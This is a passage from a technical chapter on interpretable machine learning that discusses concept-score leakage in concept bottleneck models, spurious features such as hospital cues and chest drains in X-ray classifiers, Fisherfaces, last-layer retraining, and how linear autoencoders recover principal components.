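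On birds, corrections improved the independent and sequential models but not the joint model, possibly because of how its logits were corrected. A logit has no single correct value, so Koh and colleagues replaced each one with an extreme value, the 5th or 95th percentile in the training data. Corrections worked better in the joint model that used probabilities.

They also found that corrections helped less on X-rays when the classifier was a single linear layer instead of a small network, even though the models were about equally accurate beforehand. They could not explain this. When corrections help little, then, the cause can be the classifier as well as the concept scores. For birds, they assumed that people identify attributes without mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike, which makes those results optimistic.

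### Leakage without joint training

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that freezing the scores before training the classifier does not prevent leakage, so the classifier's influence on the scores cannot be the only cause.

One experiment used MNIST digits with every four and five removed and equal numbers of odd and even digits. The concepts were "is 4" and "is 5". Both were false for every remaining digit, so their true values gave no help in telling odd from even. A network was trained to predict the two concepts and then frozen, and a classifier was fitted to its scores to identify digits as odd or even. The classifier was 69 percent accurate, where guessing would give 50 percent.

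Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a probability varies with an image's distance from the boundary between yes and no, so it also reflects other properties of the image. The "is 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component of the digits, and a classifier using only that component was 86 percent accurate. The scores contained a rough version of a feature unrelated to fours or fives.

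Scores for meaningless concepts also leak information. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues split the space of images with random planes and used the side of each plane an image fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, sequentially trained scores predicted whether a digit was even with 92.4 percent accuracy, compared with 78.3 percent for the true yes-or-no answers. The second figure is surprisingly high for random questions, but it reflects information in the concepts themselves. Only the difference of about 14 points came from using scores.

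The amount of leakage also depends on design choices that seem minor. In an artificial task with three concepts, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5 percent accuracy, and sequentially trained concept scores predicted it with 95.9 percent. Squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 reduced the second figure to 89.5 percent.

Sequential training blocks one cause of leakage, but a classifier can still exploit any extra information in the frozen concept scores. Some researchers nevertheless treat it as a complete safeguard. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls it a "zero-leakage protocol" because the label loss cannot change the scores.

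### Leakage with joint training

Mahinpei and colleagues studied joint training with a different artificial task. Each example comes from three independent random numbers, and its label is "yes" if at least two of them are positive. The concepts are the signs of the three numbers, but the model receives concept labels for only two.

The two known signs determine the label when they agree. If they differ, the label depends on the missing third sign and is equally likely to be yes or no. A classifier given only the two true signs therefore has an accuracy of 75 percent. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, is 0.875, counting ties as half.

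The jointly trained model reached an AUC of 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third sign. Each score still predicted its own concept with an AUC of at least 0.97, so checking concept accuracy would have given little reason for suspicion. But each also predicted the third sign with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with the 0.5 expected without leakage.

Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled unit to represent the missing concept, but it did not reliably learn the third sign, and the two named scores continued to leak information. In another test, removing correlations between the concept features did not solve the problem, because uncorrelated features can still depend on one another.

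It is less clear whether joint training leaks more than sequential training on the same task. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) consider joint models more prone to leakage because the classifier can shape the scores. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe the leakage as similar. Both papers cite Mahinpei and colleagues, but their sequential and joint examples use different tasks, so they can't settle the question. There is good reason to expect joint training to leak more useful information, since it adjusts the scores to include information the classifier needs, while sequential training uses only what the scores already contain.

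### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, *I*, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each concept, they compare how much the learned score *ĉ* and the true concept *c* reveal about the label, and divide by the total uncertainty about the label, *H*(*y*):

concepts-task leakage = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

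A result of 0 means the score contains no more information about the label than the true concept does. Interconcept leakage is a similar measure that compares how much information two learned scores contain about each other with how much the true concepts contain about each other.

The two X-rays in the example have the same true concept, so it can't distinguish their grades, but the learned scores determine the grade completely. Concepts-task leakage is therefore 1 in every row of the table, even at λ = 100, where the scores differ by only 0.04 and the difference barely affects the predictions. Leakage measures how much extra information the scores contain, which may be more than the classifier uses.

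To check their leakage measures, Parisini and colleagues gave each model all the true concepts and measured how much less accurate it was than a new classifier trained on those concepts. Across eight dataset settings, concepts-task leakage correlated with this gap at between 0.49 and 0.84, with a correlation of 0.72 for birds. Interconcept leakage usually had a weaker correlation. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that the two kinds of leakage tend to rise together in jointly trained models, and that poorly predicted concepts leak more about the label.

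The problem can be present even when ordinary accuracy is perfect. On computer-generated pictures of simple 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models with the same architecture, differing only in how strongly training tied the scores to their names (λ of 0.1 and 0.01). Both predicted every concept and label correctly, to the precision reported. When given the true concepts, the model with λ at 0.1 lost no accuracy compared with the new classifier, while the model with λ at 0.01 lost 67 percentage points.

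Raising λ reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, and at very high values the model sometimes learned the label poorly or leaked more again. Three other design choices also mattered:

- Logits leaked more than probabilities, because they have more room for extra information.
- Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- A linear classifier increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons when the label depended on the concepts in a nonlinear way. The concept scores then made up for what the classifier could not compute.

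As the last result shows, simplifying the classifier can make its inputs harder to interpret. This is a problem for designers, who often choose a linear classifier because its weights are easy to read.

Models had leakage close to zero when their two parts were trained independently and the first passed only yes-or-no concepts to the second. This strictest version of the two-stage pipeline loses any accuracy that depends on information outside the concepts.

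In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) instead measure how much the learned scores reveal about the label to someone who already knows all the true concepts. The two measures can disagree. If the "black wing" score also contains information about beak shape, it reveals more about the species than wing colour does, so concepts-task leakage rises. Their measure stays at zero, because someone who already knows the beak shape learns nothing new from the score. They tested it mainly on artificial data, where it usually fell as they reduced the leakage. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity and shows that it is hard to estimate.

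Ragkousis and Parbhoo use nearly the same definition but look for where leakage occurs. They fit a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to the true concepts. They then check whether the learned scores can further divide any of the groups of images at the ends of its branches. The classifier can exploit leaked information for the images in any group that can be divided this way.

### The case for allowing leakage

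*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not a defect in most real tasks, although most researchers in the field regarded it as one by 2026. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every property that will matter. When the list is incomplete, a model that uses only the listed concepts is bound to be inaccurate, and a more accurate model must get the missing information from outside the list.

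Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. The part of the representation that corrections leave unchanged must hold all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts (sufficiency). The part that a correction changes must hold what each concept contributes to predicting the label (localisation). To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the error in the label after every concept is set to its true value.

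The main experiment classified bird species using only 22 of the 112 attributes as concepts. An independent model identified the species correctly 47.6 percent of the time. A jointly trained model with the extra term, and with 500 unlabelled units alongside the 22 concepts, was correct 73.3 percent of the time. Its concept scores were almost as good, with an average AUC of 93.7 percent compared with 93.9 for the independent model, and correcting its concepts improved its species predictions further. Corrections did not help a similar joint model trained without the extra term.

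Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the classifiers' weights. On average, the independent model and the joint model with the extra term shared 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species. Two independent models that started from different random weights shared 4.45, while the independent model and a joint model without the extra term shared only 2.01.

Another test dropped the concept loss. The network received true concept values only through the extra term, which substituted them for the activations of 22 chosen units. The units still learned to predict their assigned concepts, with an average AUC of 80.8 percent, and corrections worked. So joint training can push units towards assigned meanings if the loss rewards the network for responding properly to corrections.

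These experiments refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. Parisini and colleagues had already noticed that some heavily leaking models respond well to corrections, and concluded that a good response does not rule out leakage. The evidence that leaking models are interpretable is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga complains, much as Lipton did, that critics call these models uninterpretable without defining the term, and offers the similar weights as evidence against them. But that comparison covers only the five largest weights, which leaves out most of the 500 unlabelled units, and their small contributions can add up. The leaking model was right on at least a quarter of the test photographs where the independent model was wrong, and it could hardly have done this from the 22 concepts alone. For those birds, the concept scores explain only part of the model's answer, and the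 rest depends on ordinary jointly learned features.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage explains no more and makes many more mistakes. Parisini and colleagues instead advise against a concept-based model when the list of concepts is incomplete and no further labels are available. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from the features of a local biopsy. If its scores also contain hidden information about whether the cancer has spread, a doctor cannot properly check the recommendation or safely correct a score.

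The two sides largely agree about when leakage occurs, but their advice suits different purposes. Someone identifying birds may reasonably prefer the extra accuracy, while a doctor who has to justify each decision from the listed concepts needs a model that uses only those concepts, or at least keeps any additional information in clearly separate units.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

In October 2026, researchers from both sides of this dispute jointly published *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), in which they proved that sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee that corrections help. They constructed cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, but correcting a concept increases the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount. The correction changes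 the concept's score while leaving the unlabelled features unchanged, and the classifier may respond badly to the new combination. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged in the essay that the two conditions are not enough, because the effect of a correction also depends on the classifier.

A more practical problem is that the extra loss term covers only the case where every concept is correct. A model may have hundreds of concepts, but a person will usually check only a few. Suppose a classifier adds two scores whose true values are both 1, and the network computes 1.3 and 0.7. The errors cancel, so the prediction of 2 is right. Correcting only the first score gives 1.7, which is wrong. Correcting both gives 2 again, so a test that corrects every score at once would not reveal the problem.

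Verghese and colleagues found that Espinosa Zarlenga's term reduced the harm from correcting all the concepts but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only some of them, especially when the list of concepts was incomplete. They therefore added another term, which penalises any increase in label error as concepts are corrected one after another. Training with both terms made harmful corrections much rarer and much less harmful, with little change in concept or label accuracy.

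## Features that help in one deployment and fail in another

Leaked information can make a concept model more accurate, but only while it still predicts the label. The same is true of any feature, interpretable or not, and the deployment may differ from the training data in ways the developers did not expect. Researchers call a feature spurious if it predicts the label in the training data through a link that might not hold in deployment.

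### A stamp in the corner

Suppose a classifier has to detect fractures in X-rays, and half of the X-rays show one. The training images come from a clinic that usually stamps an X-ray when a doctor suspects a fracture, so the stamp agrees with the label in 95 percent of them. The clinic that later uses the classifier stamps X-rays for unrelated reasons, so the stamp agrees with the label in only 50 percent of its images. The shape of the bone agrees with the label in 80 percent of images at both clinics. Among images with the same label, the two features are independent.

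An agreement rate of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. For the shape, the odds are 4 to 1 and the logarithm is 1.39. Because the features are independent given the label, the best classifier for the training images adds up these log-odds. It adds 2.94 if there is a stamp and subtracts 2.94 if there isn't, does the same with 1.39 for the shape, and outputs "fracture" if the total is positive. Since 1.39 is smaller than 2.94, the output always matches the stamp.

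| Classifier | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Stamp and shape | 95% | 50% |
| Shape alone | 80% | 80% |

This is the right way to combine the features for the training images, because when the stamp and the shape disagree, the stamp is right 19 times out of 23. In deployment, the shape is right four times out of five when they disagree. The classifier that uses both features would be better at any clinic where the stamp agrees with the label more than 80 percent of the time, but the training images contain no information about other clinics.

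The classifier is also overconfident in deployment. If both features indicate a fracture, the total of 4.33 corresponds to a 98.7 percent probability of one, but the true probability at the new clinic is 80 percent.

The average accuracy of 95 percent hides the problem during development. In training, the classifier is right about every image where the stamp matches the label and wrong about all the others. Researchers therefore often divide the test images into groups by label and spurious feature, and report the accuracy for the worst group, which here is 0 percent.

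Both hand-chosen and learned features can help in one deployment and fail in another. An engineer could write a stamp detector by hand, and a classifier fitted afterwards would rely on it as heavily as on a learned one. Joint training can make the problem worse, because the features are still changing while the classifier comes to rely on them. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network learns a spurious feature faster than the intended one early in training if the spurious feature is common and gives a stronger signal.

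### Faces under changing light

Principal components can fail in deployment too. Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997) showed this in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces* with photographs of five people under a lamp in different positions. They computed eigenfaces from 30 photographs with the light within 15 degrees of the camera's line of sight. They then tested the system on photographs with the light further to the side or above, identifying each face as the person in the training photograph with the most similar features.

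| Features | Errors, light 30° away | Errors, light 45° away |
|---|---|---|
| First ten eigenfaces | 4.4% | 41.5% |
| Ten eigenfaces, leaving out the first three | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Four Fisherfaces | 0% | 4.6% |

No method made any errors when the test lighting resembled the training lighting. With the light at 45 degrees, the first ten eigenfaces misidentified 27 of the 65 photographs. A change in lighting usually alters the pixels more than a change of person does, so choosing the components with the greatest variance keeps the variation due to lighting. Leaving out the first three components cut the errors by a third. However, Belhumeur and colleagues thought it unlikely that these components reflected lighting alone, so dropping them probably also removed some information about identity.

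Fisherfaces come from linear discriminant analysis, a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher developed in 1936 for classifying species. Like principal component analysis, it looks for weighted sums of the pixels, but it uses the labels. It chooses the weights *w* that maximise the ratio

*w*ᵀ*S*ʙ*w* / *w*ᵀ*S*ᴡ*w*

The matrix *S*ʙ measures how far each person's average picture lies from the average of all pictures (between-class scatter). *S*ᴡ measures how far each person's pictures lie from that person's average (within-class scatter). A high ratio of between-class to within-class scatter means the feature differs a lot between people and little between pictures of the same person. The solutions satisfy *S*ʙ*w* = λ*S*ᴡ*w*. There are always fewer solutions than classes, so five people give at most four Fisherfaces.

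In the four two-pixel pictures labelled by contrast, brightness varies only within each class and contrast varies only between the two classes. The ratio of between-class to within-class variation is therefore 0 for brightness, and computing it for contrast means dividing by zero. The same problem arises with real faces, because when there are fewer pictures than pixels, there are always some directions in which no one's pictures vary. Belhumeur and colleagues avoided it by first reducing each image to its scores on most of the principal components, then applying Fisher's method to those scores.

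Linear discriminant analysis fits features to the labels without joint training, because a formula determines the features before a classifier is fitted. When the data are images of faces, each feature is called a Fisherface and can still be displayed as an image.

Whether a lighting component is useful depends on the label. It would be the best feature for a program that reports which side the light comes from. It could also help identify people if each person always sat at their own desk under their own lamp. Fisher's method would then use lighting to tell people apart, since it would differ between people but hardly at all between pictures of the same person. The resulting feature would fail if two people swapped desks.

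Belhumeur and colleagues changed the label to whether a person was wearing glasses. Ten principal components gave an error rate of 52.6 percent, about the same as guessing, because the components don't depend on the task. A single Fisherface computed for the new label had an error rate of 5.3 percent.

Fisherfaces can also pick up features that are likely to fail elsewhere. On another set of photographs, showing 16 people, their error rate was 7.3 percent when the images showed only the inner face and 0.6 percent when they showed the whole head. The outline of the head was a powerful clue to identity. Belhumeur and colleagues warned that the whole-head results would have been much worse if hairstyles or backgrounds had varied, perhaps worse than the inner-face results.

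### Birds on new backgrounds

Convolutional networks can rely on backgrounds in the same way. Koh and colleagues tested this with the TravelingBirds dataset, which they made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. In the training images, they paired each species with its own kind of scene, so all robins might appear against the sky. They then shuffled the pairings for the test images, so all robins might appear on grass.

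The standard network, trained without concept labels, misidentified 62.7 percent of the test birds. The jointly and independently trained concept bottleneck models each misidentified 48.2 percent, and the sequentially trained one misidentified 49.6 percent. On ordinary photographs, the standard network had been the most accurate of the four.

Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that species share concepts. Each species appeared in only one kind of scene in the training images, but many species have black wings, so black wings appeared in many kinds of scene. The background was therefore a much weaker clue to concepts such as black wings than to the species.

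The joint model did as well as the independent one, even though the species labels could influence its concept scores. In this test, concept labels mattered more than whether the two parts of the model trained together. They gave only partial protection, since all three concept models still got nearly half the birds wrong. Koh and colleagues also did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. If every species with black wings had appeared at sea, the model could have learned to base its "black wing" score on the presence of water.

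### Signs of the hospital in chest X-rays

Pasted backgrounds are an artificial test, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a similar problem in 158,323 real chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent from Indiana.

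Zech and colleagues trained a convolutional network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The high score depended heavily on telling the two hospitals apart. The AUC is based on pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. In roughly three quarters of these pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so the hospital alone was enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where this information is useless, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

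To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent and varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
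| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the label, the network did better on new images from the same hospitals and tended to do worse on images from Indiana. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the network design and the number of patients were the same in every row.

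The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The hospitals also used different methods to label their images. The network trained on the full data from the first two hospitals still did better at Indiana than networks trained on either hospital alone, which had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756. Combining the data probably did no harm there, but it made the network's test results at those two hospitals much better than its results elsewhere.

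Zech and colleagues also warned about features that might work at every hospital and still be of little use to doctors. A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is often treated with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. A network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Testing the network at another hospital might not expose the problem, because hospitals everywhere use drains. The network would fail in an emergency department, where patients have not been treated yet and the diagnosis matters most.

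### Newer medical models

The problem has persisted in newer models. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays in which about three quarters of the patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.995 on test images where the presence of a drain matched the diagnosis, but 0.23 where it didn't. An AUC of 0.23 means that the network usually ranked a healthy lung with a drain above a collapsed lung without one. The test set had only 100 images, but the gap is far too large to be sampling error.

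Kina and Petersen also tested two medical foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images so that others can reuse their features. They froze the features and fitted only a small classifier. On the mismatched images, the AUC was 0.57 with one model and 0.64 with the other, compared with about 0.9 on the matched images. The classifier still relied on the drain, even with the features fixed in advance, because they contained information about the drain that helped predict the training labels.

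Foundation models for examining tissue samples also learn signs of where an image was made. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten of them and found that all strongly represented the medical centre. Only one model produced features whose similarity between images depended more on cancer type than on the medical centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that a classifier could identify the centre from the features of nine of the ten models with 93 to 99 percent accuracy, and that a later study of 20 models found none fully robust.

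However, a model may contain information about the hospital without relying on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that removed most of this information from the features of one tissue model. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the information used to detect disease was evidently separate from the information that identified the hospital.

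An interpretable design also doesn't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested such a model, along with several ordinary ones, on images from outside the hospital that supplied the training data. All of them did worse on these images, and their AUCs for predicting cancer fell by an average of 0.12.

### Finding the feature

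When an eigenface system fails under new lighting, an analyst can display the components, look for one that resembles a change in lighting, and remove it by dropping one number from the classifier's input. The other components do not change. Belhumeur and colleagues left out the first three components because other researchers had suggested that these mostly reflect lighting, so they did not have to inspect each one. The test showed that leaving them out helped.

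With a trained network, someone has to suspect a particular cue before they can check whether the network uses it. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish emergency department X-rays from inpatient ward X-rays at Mount Sinai without a mistake in 6,254 images. They learned why only when they looked through the images afterwards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1 percent against 32.8 percent), so a network could have used any of these differences to predict it.

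Some cues are harder to spot than reversed colours. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several that researchers have found in medical images, including surgical ink on skin, letters marking the left or right side, and the make of an MRI scanner. It adds that networks can use cues that are not obvious to people.

Technicians at some hospitals place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and Zech and colleagues saw that their network used it to identify the hospital. Painting over the token in every image would probably not prevent this, because other parts of the image also identify the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. They suspect the cause is small differences in how hospitals take,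 process and compress images.

An eigenface might not reveal such a difference either. A faint compression pattern spread over the whole image might affect many components slightly and dominate none. Principal components have the greatest advantage when the cue changes the pixels a lot, as lighting does.

Labels for a suspected cue make it easier to detect in both learned and hand-chosen features. Zech and colleagues computed the principal components of their network's features and found that the hospital accounted for more of the variation than pneumonia did. They could see this because they knew which hospital each X-ray came from.

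For many cues, such labels are missing or wrong. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of chest drains in a medical model by attaching 17 linear probes at different depths of its convolutional network. For pneumothorax, the probes' confidence rose sharply in the last few blocks of the network, and among healthy patients it was higher for those with a drain. This suggests that the network recognises drains in its later layers. But a program had assigned the drain labels for the healthy patients, and three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected were marked "no drain" but contained one, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

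A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the model's diagnosis changes. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that lets researchers do this by making realistic edits to existing chest X-rays, such as adding a disease. The test can show that a model relies on a cue, but someone still has to think of the right edit.

### Refitting the last layer

An engineer may not have to find the spurious feature inside the network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) kept a trained network's features, discarded its last layer, and fitted a new one to a small set of images in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

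In the stamp example, this means refitting the classifier on images where the stamp agrees with the label half the time. The odds for the stamp are then 1 to 1, so its weight falls from 2.94 to 0, while the weight on shape stays at 1.39. Accuracy in deployment rises from 50 to 80 percent. The engineer has to know that the stamp is a problem but doesn't need to know which units respond to it.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, an image collection where the task is to tell water birds from land birds. The background, water or land, matches the type of bird in 95 percent of the training images. Their other image test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to say whether someone is blond. Only 1 percent of the training images show blond men, so a network can learn to predict hair colour from signs of gender.

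| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training images. Accuracy on the worst groups rose a great deal, but average accuracy fell by about four points because the spurious feature helps on images like those used in training.

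The results imply that the networks had learned useful features as well as spurious ones, but that the last layer gave the spurious ones too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with plain grey. The original network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent without refitting. A network trained without any birds on the wrong background reached 94 percent on grey backgrounds, compared with a worst-group accuracy of 38.4 percent on normal ones. A network trained on grey backgrounds did only slightly better, at 95.5 percent.

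These networks had an advantage because they had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without this advantage, using images with a 0 or a 1 in the top half and the object to classify in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 percent of the training images, a new classifier could identify the object from the features almost as well as a network trained on the objects alone.

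This weakens one argument against jointly learned features. If refitting works, a network that fails at a new hospital may still have most of the features needed there, and engineers can use those features even if they can't interpret them. They need to know about the deployment and have a set of images in which the unreliable cue no longer predicts the label.

Earlier work had reported that refitting improved robustness even when the images used for it came from the same unbalanced data as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no improvement when the groups had the same proportions as in training. They traced the earlier gains to steps that indirectly made the groups more equal, such as using the same number of images for each label. The stamp example also shows no improvement, because refitting on images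 with 95 percent agreement gives the same weight of 2.94.

One version of the method gives more weight to images that the original network got wrong. In the stamp example, those are the images where the stamp is misleading, so an engineer could reduce its influence without knowing that it exists. In practice, the engineer usually has to know about the cue anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all methods for dealing with spurious features use images labelled with the cue to choose their settings, even if they don't train on those images.

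### When refitting is not enough

A new last layer can only use information that the features contain. Kirichenko and colleagues could no longer recover the object in the two-part images accurately by refitting the last layer when the object was a small colour photograph of a car or truck and the digit matched the label in every training image. The digit was so much easier to learn that the network had learned too little about the photograph. With simpler objects, such as clothes or other digits, refitting worked well even when the digit always matched the label.

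Refitting the last layer also only slightly reduced the tendency of ImageNet networks to classify objects by texture instead of shape. On images where the two conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified objects by shape 21.4 percent of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 percent, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0 to 65.1 percent. A network trained only on such altered images classified by shape 81.4 percent of the time.

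Individual features may also mix useful and spurious information. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) studied this with similar two-part images. They replaced the photograph and then the digit with one from another image, and measured how much each change affected the network's output. The photograph accounted for 69.9 percent of the total effect in the original network and 81.6 percent after refitting. In a network trained on images where the digit was no help, the photograph accounted for 95.6 percent.

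Chew and Wang traced the cause to the averaging of each filter's output over the whole image, which many convolutional networks do just before the last layer. At any one position, a filter's output usually depended on either the photograph or the digit, but which one it depended on varied across positions, so averaging combined the two in a single number. The last layer can change the weight on that number but cannot separate its parts. When they replaced the plain average with one that used learned weights for each position, and refitted it together with the last layer, the photograph's share rose to 95.2 percent.

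In the chest drain experiment, refitting the last layer raised the AUC on mismatched images from 0.23 to 0.45, still worse than guessing. But Kina and Petersen showed that this did not mean the network had failed to learn what a collapsed lung looks like. They left the network unchanged and adjusted its final scores separately for patients with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. In the stamp example, this means subtracting 2.94 from the total when there is a stamp and adding 2.94 when there isn't, which leaves only the evidence from the shape.

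The adjustment raised the AUC on mismatched images to 0.73 and lowered it on matched images from 0.995 to 0.73. So the network had learned to recognise some signs of the disease itself, although this was almost undetectable in its original scores. The adjustment works only if someone records whether each new patient has a drain.

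## Whether joint training, depth or learning itself causes the difficulty

Freezing a trained network and refitting its last layer makes its features no easier to name, although the new classifier did not shape them. Joint training is only one difference between these features and principal components. A typical unit in a convolutional network also depends on labels, is computed through nonlinearities, sits several layers above the pixels, and is one of hundreds. Other kinds of features have only some of these properties, so comparing them helps separate the possible causes.

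| Feature | Shaped by a classifier's errors | Depends on labels | Nonlinear | Several layers deep | Usual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component | no | no | no | no | tens |
| Feature of a linear autoencoder | no | no | no | no | tens |
| Linear discriminant | no | yes | no | no | fewer than the classes |
| Feature of a network trained without labels | no | no | yes | yes | hundreds or more |
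| Unit in a convolutional classifier | yes | yes | yes | yes | hundreds or more |

### Losing the components without depth or labels

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input from a short list of features. In a linear autoencoder, the encoder *W*₁ computes *k* weighted sums of the pixels, and the decoder *W*₂ rebuilds the picture from them. Gradient descent adjusts both to reduce the squared error

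‖*X* − *W*₂*W*₁*X*‖²

where each column of *X* is a centred picture. Principal component analysis minimises the same error, so one might expect the two methods to produce the same features.

A linear autoencoder's features usually don't match the principal components, because they can be re-mixed just as in a linear classifier network. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, point out that replacing the encoder *W*₁ with *GW*₁ and the decoder *W*₂ with *W*₂*G*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *G*, leaves the product *W*₂*W*₁ unchanged, and therefore the error too. The best product keeps exactly the part of each picture that the first *k* principal components can describe, which lies in what is called the principal subspace. The error does not determine which directions within that subspace become the features.

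Suppose the two-pixel camera gains a third pixel that barely changes and is uncorrelated with the other two. The principal components are then brightness, contrast and the third pixel, with variances of 9, 1 and 0.1. A fully trained autoencoder with two features ignores the third pixel, as principal component analysis with two components would. But its features could be brightness and contrast, the left and right pixels (L and R), or 3L − R and L + 2R. Each pair can rebuild the first two pixels perfectly. With only one feature, the autoencoder would recover brightness, apart from its sign and scale, because there would be no second feature to mix it with.

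Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, proposed recovering the principal components from the trained weights with a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition. This surprised Kunin and colleagues, because the weights should not have contained enough information to identify the components. They read the code and found that Plaut had trained the autoencoder with a common penalty on large weights, λ(‖*W*₁‖² + ‖*W*₂‖²), and they proved that this penalty makes the method work.

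The penalty rules out some re-mixing. Suppose a feature's encoder and decoder weights each have a total squared size of 1. Doubling the encoder weights and halving the decoder weights does not change the reconstruction, but it raises the combined squared size from 2 to 4.25. Rotating the features leaves the combined size unchanged, so the penalty allows any rotation and the individual features remain arbitrary.

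However, the penalty also shrinks the decoder by a different amount along each component, to √(1 − λ/*v*) of its former size, where *v* is the component's variance. In the example, with λ = 0.36 and the error averaged over the pictures, the decoder shrinks to 0.98 of its former size along brightness and 0.8 along contrast, no matter how the features are rotated. The singular value decomposition finds brightness and contrast because they are the directions with the largest and smallest of these values.

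In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) studied two ways to make each feature match one principal component. One gives each feature a different penalty, so the best solution assigns the direction of greatest variance to the feature with the smallest penalty. The other, nested dropout, repeatedly picks a random cut-off and removes all the features after it. When only the first feature remains, it can best rebuild the pictures by matching the first component.

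The ordered components are the best solution under both methods, but ordinary gradient descent reaches them slowly. The reconstruction error falls quickly as the autoencoder finds the subspace, and then the features rotate towards the components while the loss barely changes. An engineer watching the loss could therefore stop training while every feature was still a mixture of components. Bao and colleagues found that convergence slows further with more features, and devised a much faster update rule that rotates the features directly. According to *PCAE* (2026), penalties of this kind do not extend to nonlinear autoencoders.

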